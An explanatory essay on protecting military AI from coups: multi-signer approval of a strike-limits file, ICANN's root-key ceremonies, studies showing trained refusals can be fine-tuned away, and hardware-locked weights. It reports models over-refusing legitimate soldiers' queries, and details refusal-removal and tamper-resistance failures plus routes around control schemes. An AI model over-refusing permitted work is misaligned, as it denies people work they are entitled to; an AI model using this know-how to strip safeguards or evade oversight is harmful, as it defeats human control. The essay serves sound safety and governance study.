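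Judges with secure tenure are harder to pressure, and a court can keep one on call at all hours. But judges know little about military operations and would probably hear only the government's side. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, and it has granted the great majority of requests. Requiring a judge's approval adds little protection if the judge almost always agrees. There is also a risk that a judge who misunderstands the war might block a change during an invasion, which could lead to deaths.

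An inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a department, would understand the ministry better. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. If they had held signing keys, their replacements could have used the keys for months before the ruling.

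Military lawyers already advise commanders on whether a strike is legal, so they are well placed to judge a change to the file. But they are also officers in the chain of command, and a defense minister can remove them, as Defense Secretary Hegseth did with the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force in February 2025. Requiring their signature would therefore help against a reckless commander but not against the minister.

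The vendor knows the model best and doesn't take orders from the ministry. Critics object that nobody elected it, and that it could withhold its signature to win a dispute over money. The vendor may also know little about what it is approving, because government contracts often forbid it to retain any data, according to Forethought.

An allied government is the most independent signer on the list, because no president can dismiss it, but it is also the hardest for a state to accept. The ally would learn about military plans from the changes it had to approve, and its spies or politicians might pass them on. If the two countries fell out, the ally could refuse a change that the state needed to defend itself.

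Suppose a state gives one key each to the ministry, its senior military lawyer, a judge, and the leaders of the two main parties on the defence committee. If changes require three of the five keys, a head of government who commands the first two holders needs only a loyal party colleague on the committee. Requiring four keys would mean also getting approval from either the judge or the opposition leader, but it would make urgent changes harder.

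Many officials would object to any outside signer. President Trump's national-security memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). Supporters can reply that outside signers give no orders and can only leave the existing limits in force. This reply is weaker when enemy troops hold a town inside the border, because a signer's refusal to change the limits then determines whether the army can use the system against them.

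### Easy to tighten, slow to loosen

Removing a ban on strikes at home is usually more dangerous than adding one, so removal can require more approvals. A designer might let any two of the five signers shrink the area where strikes are allowed but require four to enlarge it permanently.

Letting a single signer tighten the limits would be too risky. If each signer would wrongly impose a ban with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 0.41. An enemy who stole one key could also forbid every strike during an invasion. Requiring two signers lowers the chance of a wrongful ban to 0.08. A single signer could still be allowed to pause a change once, for perhaps 48 hours, while the others reconsider.

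Software can check whether a new map is stricter than the old one, but the same test doesn't work for a trained refusal, because retraining a model to refuse more requests about domestic targets might make it more willing to help with something else. The safe course is to treat every retraining as a possible loosening of the limits.

When several people must sign a change that loosens the limits, a waiting period also gives anyone who signed under threat a chance to withdraw. After President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, parliament voted to end it about two and a half hours later. A one-day wait on changes to military software would have outlasted that crisis. Conspirators who plan ahead could submit their change several days before they act, so the wait helps only if people outside the plot learn of the change when it is submitted.

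### Emergencies, lost keys and deadlock

An invasion may not leave time for a waiting period or four signatures. In an emergency, American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve surveillance without a court order, but requires an application to the court within seven days. A similar rule for the limits file might let two signers open the occupied strip to strikes for 72 hours. The planning system would then restore the old border unless four signers had agreed to the change.

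The emergency route is much easier to abuse. With the same probabilities as before, the chance that at least two of five signers would approve a bad change is 0.08, compared with 0.0005 for at least four of five. If the same two signers could renew an emergency change every three days, they could keep it in force indefinitely without the others. A designer could allow only one emergency change a month and confine it to land within, say, 50 kilometres of the frontier. If the capital is further away than that, two signers could never permit strikes there, even if an enemy army had entered the city.

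Signers can also block a change by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for people who design such systems, had to cancel an election. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that decrypting the result required material from all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, lost his. heise online's *WTF* observes that the association seemed to fear collusion much more than locking itself out.

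Turner reports that the association replaced Yung and adopted a 2-of-3 rule for the new vote. If each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 6 percent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.1 percent. But two trustees can now conspire without the third. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned the year before that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities. Politicians or judges with a signing key would probably need more training than cryptographers do.

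The association could hold its election again, but an army that can't change its limits during a war has no such remedy. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) argues that years of international talks have established the principle of human control over military AI without settling who must do what, or what happens when control fails. For a k-of-n rule, someone has to decide in advance who replaces a dead or missing signer. If the head of government appoints the replacements, a coup leader could arrest three signers and declare them missing. Each signing body should choose its own replacement signers before any crisis and keep a spare key far from the capital.

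### The internet's root key

A k-of-n system has protected part of the internet since 2010. The domain name system translates website names into network addresses, and a chain of signatures protects those translations from forgery. A subsidiary of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the single root key at the start of that chain.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the key. All seven must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign, a company that helps run the root. The key is stored whole in a sealed device that, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains, can destroy the key if it detects tampering. Secret sharing protects the backups. Seven other people each hold a share of the key that encrypts them, and any five can restore that key. Each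 of the seven must prove every year that they still have their share.

The policy also publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, which is 11223344 on every card. The PIN resembles the Minuteman's eight zeros, but the key is protected by locking up the cards, not by the PIN. The cards are in safe deposit boxes inside the secure building, and the officers take the box keys home.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* says officers usually meet four times a year, each time signing the working keys for a three-month period. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information*. Outsiders can therefore check who was present and what they did, which a signature alone wouldn't reveal.

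In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, and slides from ICANN (2020) show that staff worried about finishing the key signing ceremony before the officers had to fly home. They completed it four days late. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the officers live in different parts of the world by design, to reduce risk, but that this made it harder to bring them together.

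ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, starting with an ordinary ceremony if three officers could attend. Staff also considered using three officers' cards in their absence, either by having the officers send their box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The Register (2020) reported that the officers wrapped their keys in opaque material and mailed them in tamper-proof bags. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff stood in for four of them. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows that they signed nine months of keys instead of three and broadcast the ceremony live.

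This was a sensible way to handle the emergency, and the officers consented by mailing their keys. But ICANN could have drilled the boxes, so the 3-of-7 rule depended partly on ICANN's restraint. The rule also depended on a policy that a committee can change without the officers' approval. The operator revised that policy on April 7, 2020, about two weeks before the ceremony, to allow for the extra signatures. ICANN had no reason to misuse the root key, and a large technical community was watching. A ministry would have a motive to drill during a coup, so the signers of a military limits file should keep their keys in their own buildings.

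ICANN's system also has a waiting period. When the operator introduces a new root key, computers that follow the automatic procedure must see it for 30 days before they trust it, as ICANN explains. This gives the operator time to notice and cancel a key that a thief has introduced. The first change of root key was in October 2018, a year late, because data showed that many network operators weren't ready. The operator could wait because the old key still worked, but an army under attack often can't keep using its old limits.

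### Proposals for military AI

Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, proposes dividing control over the forces themselves. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would limit the damage if an approval rule failed. If one set of signers controlled the limits for 20 brigades, conspirators would need to win over only that set. If each brigade had its own signers, conspirators would have to win over many sets, though the state would also have many more signing keys to protect.

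A reader who replied to Forethought on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup would also make it easier for AI systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize the state and couldn't easily use people to control the AI. If so, requiring several people to approve a change would guard against the AI as well as the plotters, but only if no AI system held a signing key or wrote the one summary that every signer read.

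In its later article, Forethought lists multi-party authorization among the rules it would like someone to develop for autonomous weapons, along with geofencing and a cap on the autonomous force that one person can command. It also suggests sunset clauses and governance boards with several stakeholders for any AI project the government runs itself. The suggestions are brief, and Forethought invites others to work out the details.

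The article accepts that such rules may slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting a democracy is pointless if it then loses to a foreign rival. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Requiring approval for changes to the limits fits this preference well, because the signers have nothing to do while the limits stay the same. Under a 3-of-5 rule, ten changes a year would take 30 signatures. Applying the same rule to every strike would require 3,000 signatures a day from an army planning 1,000 daily strikes, and the signers would soon stop reading what they signed.

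## Whether a state that holds the weights can train refusals away

An approval rule controls which files a device will accept, but a ministry that holds a model's weights can copy them to another computer and retrain the copy there. The model in the strike-planning system is supposed to refuse to draft a strike on a domestic city, whatever the limits file says. If the ministry can train that refusal away, the refusal restrains the officers who use the system but not the ministry that owns it. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from published models on budgets far smaller than a state's. They know less about what else changes in a model when they remove its refusals.

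### Why a trained refusal is not a lock

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible continuation is and picks one of the likelier ones. To train a refusal, developers collect requests that the model should decline and adjust the weights until the opening words of a refusal become very likely after such requests. Suppose this raises the probability of a refusal from 5 percent to 99 percent when someone asks for a strike on the capital. The training does so through small changes to many weights, including some that the model also uses for grammar, geography and the range of aircraft. Further training can lower the probability in the same way that earlier training raised it.

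A permissive action link works because the person holding the bomb lacks the code. A state that holds a model's weights needs no such secret to train the refusals away. The state also gets feedback that a bomb thief doesn't. A thief who enters eleven of twelve digits correctly can't tell how close the guess was, because the weapon stays locked. An engineer who retrains a model can measure how often it still refuses after each round and continue from the version that refuses least. If a round of training spoils the model, the engineer can go back to an earlier copy.

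Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of these models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone who runs a model can also switch off its runtime filters. A state that holds a vendor's weights can do everything a hobbyist can do with a downloaded model, and it has more money and engineers.

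### What soldiers asked, and what the models refused

EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, tested how often language models refuse soldiers' questions (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, March 2026). US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without help from AI. They chose questions that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse. The team put the queries to 31 public models and 3 military ones. The public models answered between 1.5 and 66.7 percent of the queries.

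| Public model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Evaded (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model counted as evading a query if it gave only a vague answer or changed the subject. The blank answers probably came from runtime filters, which FitzGerald and colleagues expect a military customer could remove fairly easily. The models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

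The veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't show how often models would refuse a soldier in ordinary work. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. It published one of its two larger sets of queries, both written by AI models, but not the veterans' set.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) got very different results with multiple-choice questions about military doctrine. Two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, refused almost nothing, while DeepSeek R1, the public model that refused least in the EdgeRunner study, refused questions in nine of ARMOR's categories. Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on the questions, and a ministry would have to measure them using its own questions.

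EdgeRunner altered one of its own models to remove refusals. The share of the veterans' queries that the model answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent, while its performance on military tasks fell by an average of about 2 percent. Raising the share to about 93 percent lowered performance by about 14 percent.

All these queries were legitimate requests for information, and none was an unlawful order. For one of the larger sets, the team deleted queries about illegal activities. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model would refuse to plan an attack on its own country's citizens, or whether that refusal would survive the training. An officer who is annoyed that a model won't explain terrorist tactics may still want one that refuses to help with a massacre. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing only the refusals that get in the way of missions and keeping other safety behaviour,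 though they did not test how well training can remove one and keep the other.

The model that EdgeRunner altered began as gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which EdgeRunner had then trained for military work. Before the alteration, it answered 3.0 percent of the queries, the same share as the original gpt-oss-20b, so the refusals had survived training that did not target them. But other studies have found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a ministry that trains a model on its manuals should check the refusals afterwards if it wants to keep them.

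### Training meant to survive tampering

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that an attacker can't easily train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presents a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that retraining does little to remove its safeguards. The paper covers limits on dangerous knowledge as well as refusals of harmful requests, and describes the method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks the team had considered.

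Qi and colleagues soon challenged this result, finding that the defence held up poorly against fine-tuning and that the defended models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Che and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Tamirisa's team had tested the defence against attacks the team had thought of, but a defence also has to withstand attacks that others devise later.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which an army would notice at once.

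The broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly each model complied. To exclude models that tampering had wrecked, it counted only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one form of tampering, including the five with special defences, among them the one from Tamirisa's team.

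These requests were plainly harmful, so the result is more relevant to unlawful orders than EdgeRunner's is. The test contained no military orders, but since other refusals of harmful requests failed, it is hard to believe that a refusal to bomb the capital would survive. The 21 models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, though Hossain and colleagues extended the work to models with 32 and 70 billion. A developer with a much larger model might have a better defence that nobody outside has tested, but a ministry that wants the refusals gone would have a strong reason to test it.

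*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) identifies fundamental theoretical limits on defences that try to slow down retraining, and suggests that researchers turn to cryptography or to changes in how models are built. One cryptographic option would be to encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular chips.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also prevent some harmful answers by never teaching the model the relevant facts. Anyone who wants those answers must then train the model on new material that contains the facts, whereas retraining can quickly bring back knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold.

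O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 percent of the main training text. The resulting models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but matched an unfiltered model on general tests. The team then trained the filtered models on the missing material. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences the team compared it with.

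That attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and they place more hope in good training material being hard to find. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute even this limited success. They attacked the same published models with a different method. After 293 steps, the filtered model correctly answered 69.3 percent of the questions used in its retraining, compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. On questions held back from the retraining, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54 percent compared with 60 percent.

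Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against tampering. They ran each attack only three times, for far fewer than 10,000 steps, which is not enough to establish that conclusion. But Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically, without relying on the experiments, that the amount of harmful information in a model at release can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. A developer who wants to promise that a filtered model will resist retraining would need some further argument.

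Filtering also works less well for controlling behaviour. Casper and colleagues find that it can remove knowledge of whole scientific fields fairly durably, but not simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, so they are partly assessing their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

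O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove, whereas a model can pick up a willingness to comply from almost anything. Two earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Their explanation was that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. If they are right, a model that had read nothing about coups might be worse at recognising an order that was part of one.

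Omission suits military limits badly, as the strike-planning system shows. The army wants a model that knows about targets, routes and weapons, and the rule restricts only where the army may use those skills. Planning an attack on a bridge in the capital takes the same knowledge as planning one on a bridge abroad, so a developer can't remove the first ability and keep the second.

The developer could try leaving detailed knowledge of the home country out of the model, but the army would need that knowledge if the country were invaded. An officer could also supply a map with the request. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous facts when someone included them in the question.

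A broader filter would remove more useful training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that removing whole documents also removes good material, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. A developer who filtered out everything about air strikes would lose much of military history and the law of war, which a model needs to recognise an illegal order.

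Leaving knowledge out of a model works better for things an army should never do anywhere. Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so outside defensive research an armed force has no legitimate need for a model that can help make them. A developer could omit that knowledge from a military model without making the model worse at lawful tasks.

### What a ministry would need

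The ministry would first need the weights, which are the hardest thing to obtain without the vendor's help. A vendor that serves its model only from its own cloud never hands them over. Some arrangements under discussion would bring the weights closer to the state. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon wants companies to train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Before this plan, it had let models read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would get access only in rare cases and with security clearance. Control of the retrained copy matters more for the limits than ownership of the data. If the vendor's staff can rarely enter the building, they will struggle to know how later training has changed the model.

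Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Those figures are for models much smaller than a leading vendor's. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and training it usually takes several times as much memory. But even if the ministry had to rent 200 chips for a week at $3 an hour each, it would pay about $100,000, less than a defence ministry spends on a single guided missile.

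Good training material is expensive when it has to teach a model knowledge it lacks. The collection of dangerous biology questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that the need for experts could be a serious obstacle for an attacker. A ministry that wants to remove a refusal hardly faces this obstacle, because the model can already plan a strike and the ministry employs people who plan them.

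Retraining a model also takes engineers. The EdgeRunner paper has 20 authors, but much of the work it describes is building and running tests, so a ministry would not need a large team. The few engineers it did need could object or tell someone outside. A head of government can't retrain a model alone, so the need for engineers is a check, though a weak one compared with the need for battalions in past coups.

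The engineers might weaken a safeguard without realising it. An army has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal team. If the ministry ordered its engineers to fix that, most of them would see nothing wrong with the order. But the change might also weaken the model's refusal to plan strikes at home, and nobody would notice unless someone tested for it.

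Finally, the ministry would have to test the altered model before trusting it in combat, which would probably take longer than the training. A trained refusal could therefore delay a leader who wanted to use the system against the capital within days. But if the ministry had altered a copy months earlier so that it could answer ordinary military questions, that copy would already be in service. The refusal would still restrain a commander or an operator, because neither has the weights or the engineers to change them.

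### What the ministry could not be sure of

The simplest way to check whether the refusals are gone is to make many forbidden requests and count how many the model refuses. Suppose the ministry tries 221 on the altered model, the same number the veterans wrote, and it refuses none. Its true refusal rate could still be around 1.4 percent, because a model with that rate would refuse none of the 221 about 4 percent of the time. An army planning 1,000 strikes a day might then meet 14 refusals a day. If the model refused none of 3,000 requests, the army might still meet about one a day. Both estimates assume that the test resembles real use, and a request made during a coup may be unlike anything the testers tried.

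Damage to the model's other abilities is harder to find than a refusal, because an officer sees a refusal immediately but may not notice a slightly worse route or a wrong fuel calculation. In one of EdgeRunner's altered versions, scores on a combat-medicine test barely changed, while scores on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16 percent. The researchers found no clear pattern in the wrong answers from heavily altered versions. These models reasoned at the same length as before but made more mistakes.

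Hossain and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this. When they removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some altered models complied with harmful requests but may have been too damaged to give useful help. A ministry that looked only at the refusal rate could mistake such a model for a success.

The ministry might also lose refusals that it wanted to keep. A military model should still refuse to reveal soldiers' personal details or to obey instructions that an enemy has hidden in a captured document. To check that it does, the ministry would need separate tests for each kind of refusal and would have to repeat them after every round of training.

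An overseer who wants the refusals to stay could tell from a changed hash that somebody had altered the weights, but not which refusals were gone. The ministry could say the change improved the model's answers to medical questions, and that might be true even though refusals had also been removed.

These uncertainties give a state reason to test carefully, but they probably wouldn't stop it from training refusals away. A government preparing a coup might accept an AI planner that made more mistakes, because human planners could refuse.

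### Models that never learned to refuse

A ministry that can't get a vendor's weights, or doesn't trust an altered model, can start with an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. For many military tasks, a model that is a year behind would be good enough. EdgeRunner built its military model this way. OpenAI serves the Pentagon only from the cloud, but it can't recall the weights it has published. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, more than three million times a month.

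The Pentagon's newer suppliers include companies that publish weights. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* lists later agreements with Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Nvidia, for example, makes the open-weight Nemotron models, two of which EdgeRunner tested. These agreements make the department less dependent on vendors that don't publish their weights, but they don't show that it plans to remove any refusals.

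FitzGerald and colleagues prefer to train a military model without refusals from the start. Developers usually train a model in stages. It first learns language and facts from an enormous amount of text, then learns from selected examples how to behave, including when to refuse. EdgeRunner wants a military developer to do all of the later stage, and perhaps part of the earlier one, without examples that teach the unwanted refusals. It believes this is the only way to eliminate refusals without reducing performance. The company sells military models and would benefit if armed forces agreed, but the performance losses it measured after removing refusals support its argument.

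Some developers already keep safety training separate from the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one model for ability and a second for safety, then training the final model to imitate both. A developer working this way could presumably make a military version by changing or omitting the safety model. Someone with only the finished weights could not do this, because by then the two kinds of training have merged.

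A state can also ask the vendor to train refusals away. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reported that American forces could now use special versions of two companies' models. A week later *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

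OpenAI denied agreeing to this. According to Punto Informatico, a spokesperson said that the document was an early draft from the department, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract didn't contain it. The department first called the document final and later a draft, and The Intercept pointed out that nothing in it was marked as a draft. These accounts leave some doubt about how the wording got into the file, but OpenAI's denial confirms that the department proposed it. The document doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing, so the department may have had ordinary questions like the veterans' in mind.

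If one vendor's model refuses a task, the state can switch to another vendor. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said that about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month, about seven months after the break with the company (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The dispute was over contract terms, but a department with several suppliers could also replace a model because of its trained refusals, and could do so faster because the other models would already be running on its networks.

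## Tying a model's limits to the hardware it runs on

A state can retrain a model only if it can read and change the weights. A vendor could therefore encrypt the weights before delivery and arrange for the key to reach only a chip that runs the approved model with the approved limits. The state would have the file and the computers but couldn't open the file by itself. This is the nearest equivalent of a permissive action link for an AI model, and companies already sell some of the parts.

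### From an encrypted file to a running model

Computers have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data before working on it. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, encrypts it, and stops the operating system and the machine's administrators from reading it.

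Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe a working example in which an encrypted AI model analyses sample health data. For the strike-planning system, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and sends the file to the ministry. It gives the key to a key service, a computer that another party runs somewhere else.
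2. When a ministry computer starts, its processor records a hash of each piece of software it loads. Here it would also record hashes of the weights file and the limits file.
3. The processor signs these hashes with a secret key of its own, which the manufacturer vouches for. This is remote attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running, which others can check from a distance. The statement includes a new public key that the protected area has just made.
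4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If someone has removed the border check or moved the border, a hash doesn't match and the service withholds the key.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can open the reply and decrypt the weights.

Secure boot also blocks altered software, but an owner can often turn it off, and attestation would reveal that to the key service.

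Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes controls the limits, because a new version of the limits file will not work until its hash is on the list. In the NIST example, two services apply separate policies before the machine gets the key. A broker compares the chip's statement with its reference values, then requests the key from a key store, which decides separately whether to release it. A court could run the broker while the ministry runs the key store. But the key store holds the whole key, so the ministry could release it without asking the court.

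Splitting the key into shares would be safer. The court, the ministry and the committee would each check the chip's statement and send its own share directly to the protected area, which would combine them. None of the three would have the whole key, although the vendor that made the key might have kept a copy.

Attestation reveals little about how a model will behave. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that overseers of AI agents need to know more than that an agent runs on verified hardware. Like a valid signature, a matching hash shows only that the weights are the approved ones, so someone must test the model's refusals beforehand. The NIST example also shares a weakness with secure boot, because the attestation statement covers only the machine's state at startup.

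### How this differs from a PAL

| | Nuclear weapon with a PAL | Model tied to its chip |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock disables | A switch in the arming circuit | The whole weights file |
| What it checks | The code that the crew enters | The software, weights and limits that the machine has loaded |
| How long it stays open | Until the crew uses or relocks the weapon | Until the machine shuts down or its permission expires |
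| What a failed attack costs | The weapon | One chip, since the file can be copied |

A permissive action link (PAL) places no condition on the target. The main advantage of the key service is that it would send the key only to a machine with the border rule in place, so even a minister with full authority to order a strike couldn't run the model without the rule.

Encryption is also harder to bypass than a switch. A technician who wires around an open switch may get a working bomb, but an encrypted weights file is useless without the key.

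Once unlocked, however, a model is more exposed than a bomb. A crew unlocks a bomb shortly before using it, whereas a planning system may run for months with its weights decrypted inside the chip. Throughout that time, the chip has to protect the weights from its owners, who can physically tamper with it.

The generals' objection to PALs also applies here. If a headquarters loses its network and its computers restart, the key can't arrive. Engineers could let a machine keep the key for, say, a month, but the machine could then keep using the old limits for a month after the approvers had tightened them.

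### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most complete proposal for enforcing rules in hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlined a processor that checks whether a chip complies with rules, using software that several parties renew with their signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea, mainly for agreements between states that don't trust one another. Two such states might agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model.

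A small processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between each AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, sign statements about the chip's work, and block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public so that rival states can check it for hidden controls. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests building the guarantee processor into the network card, which other companies might be able to replace without the chip maker's help.

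A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. In one design, its walls contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or pierces it. A detection circuit then erases the keys and can destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the machine. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that an enemy can't trigger it remotely.

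An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so the enclosure has to let heat out without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or removing the heat through a sealed loop of liquid.

Changing the rules would need k-of-n approval, and different kinds of change could need different numbers of signatures.

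An owner who disliked a stricter rule could refuse to install it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence, perhaps every three months. The licence would state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. A courier could deliver licences on a memory stick to computers with no network connection. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner can block any shutdown message.

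Expiry gives great power to whoever issues the licences. If the signers quarrelled or an enemy killed them, the army's computers would stop working within three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report in the series, discusses a basic set of rules to fall back on. The planning system's fallback might allow strikes abroad but not inside the border. Petrie and Aarne warn that if nobody can revoke the fallback, nobody can repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

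FlexHEG would also let owners commit their chips to certain rules for a fixed term. They could not withdraw during that term, and others could verify the commitment. A government could use this to lock the border rule until after the next election, so that it couldn't loosen the rule to stay in power.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a bargain that would suit a vendor and a defence ministry. A developer's model would run on chips that another state controls. The state would get private access that the developer couldn't revoke, and the developer would know that the state couldn't alter the model, copy it or remove its safeguards. This would address the Pentagon's fear that a supplier will cut off service and the supplier's fear that a customer will retrain the model. But permanent access is incompatible with licences that expire, so the parties would have to give up either that access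 or the power to force stricter rules on the chip.

### What exists in 2026

Confidential computing is already on the market. The NIST example ran on a rented Microsoft cloud machine with an Intel processor. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has its own protected area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the H100 as the most relevant current product for governing AI, but concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

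*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, lists gaps in newer chips too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the protections of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential-computing products are supposed to withstand.

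Large models create a further difficulty because they run on many chips at once, often in several servers. In April 2025, Nvidia's system did not yet protect a model spread over more than one server. The computing power needed for encryption shouldn't be an obstacle, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 percent of the H100's capacity.

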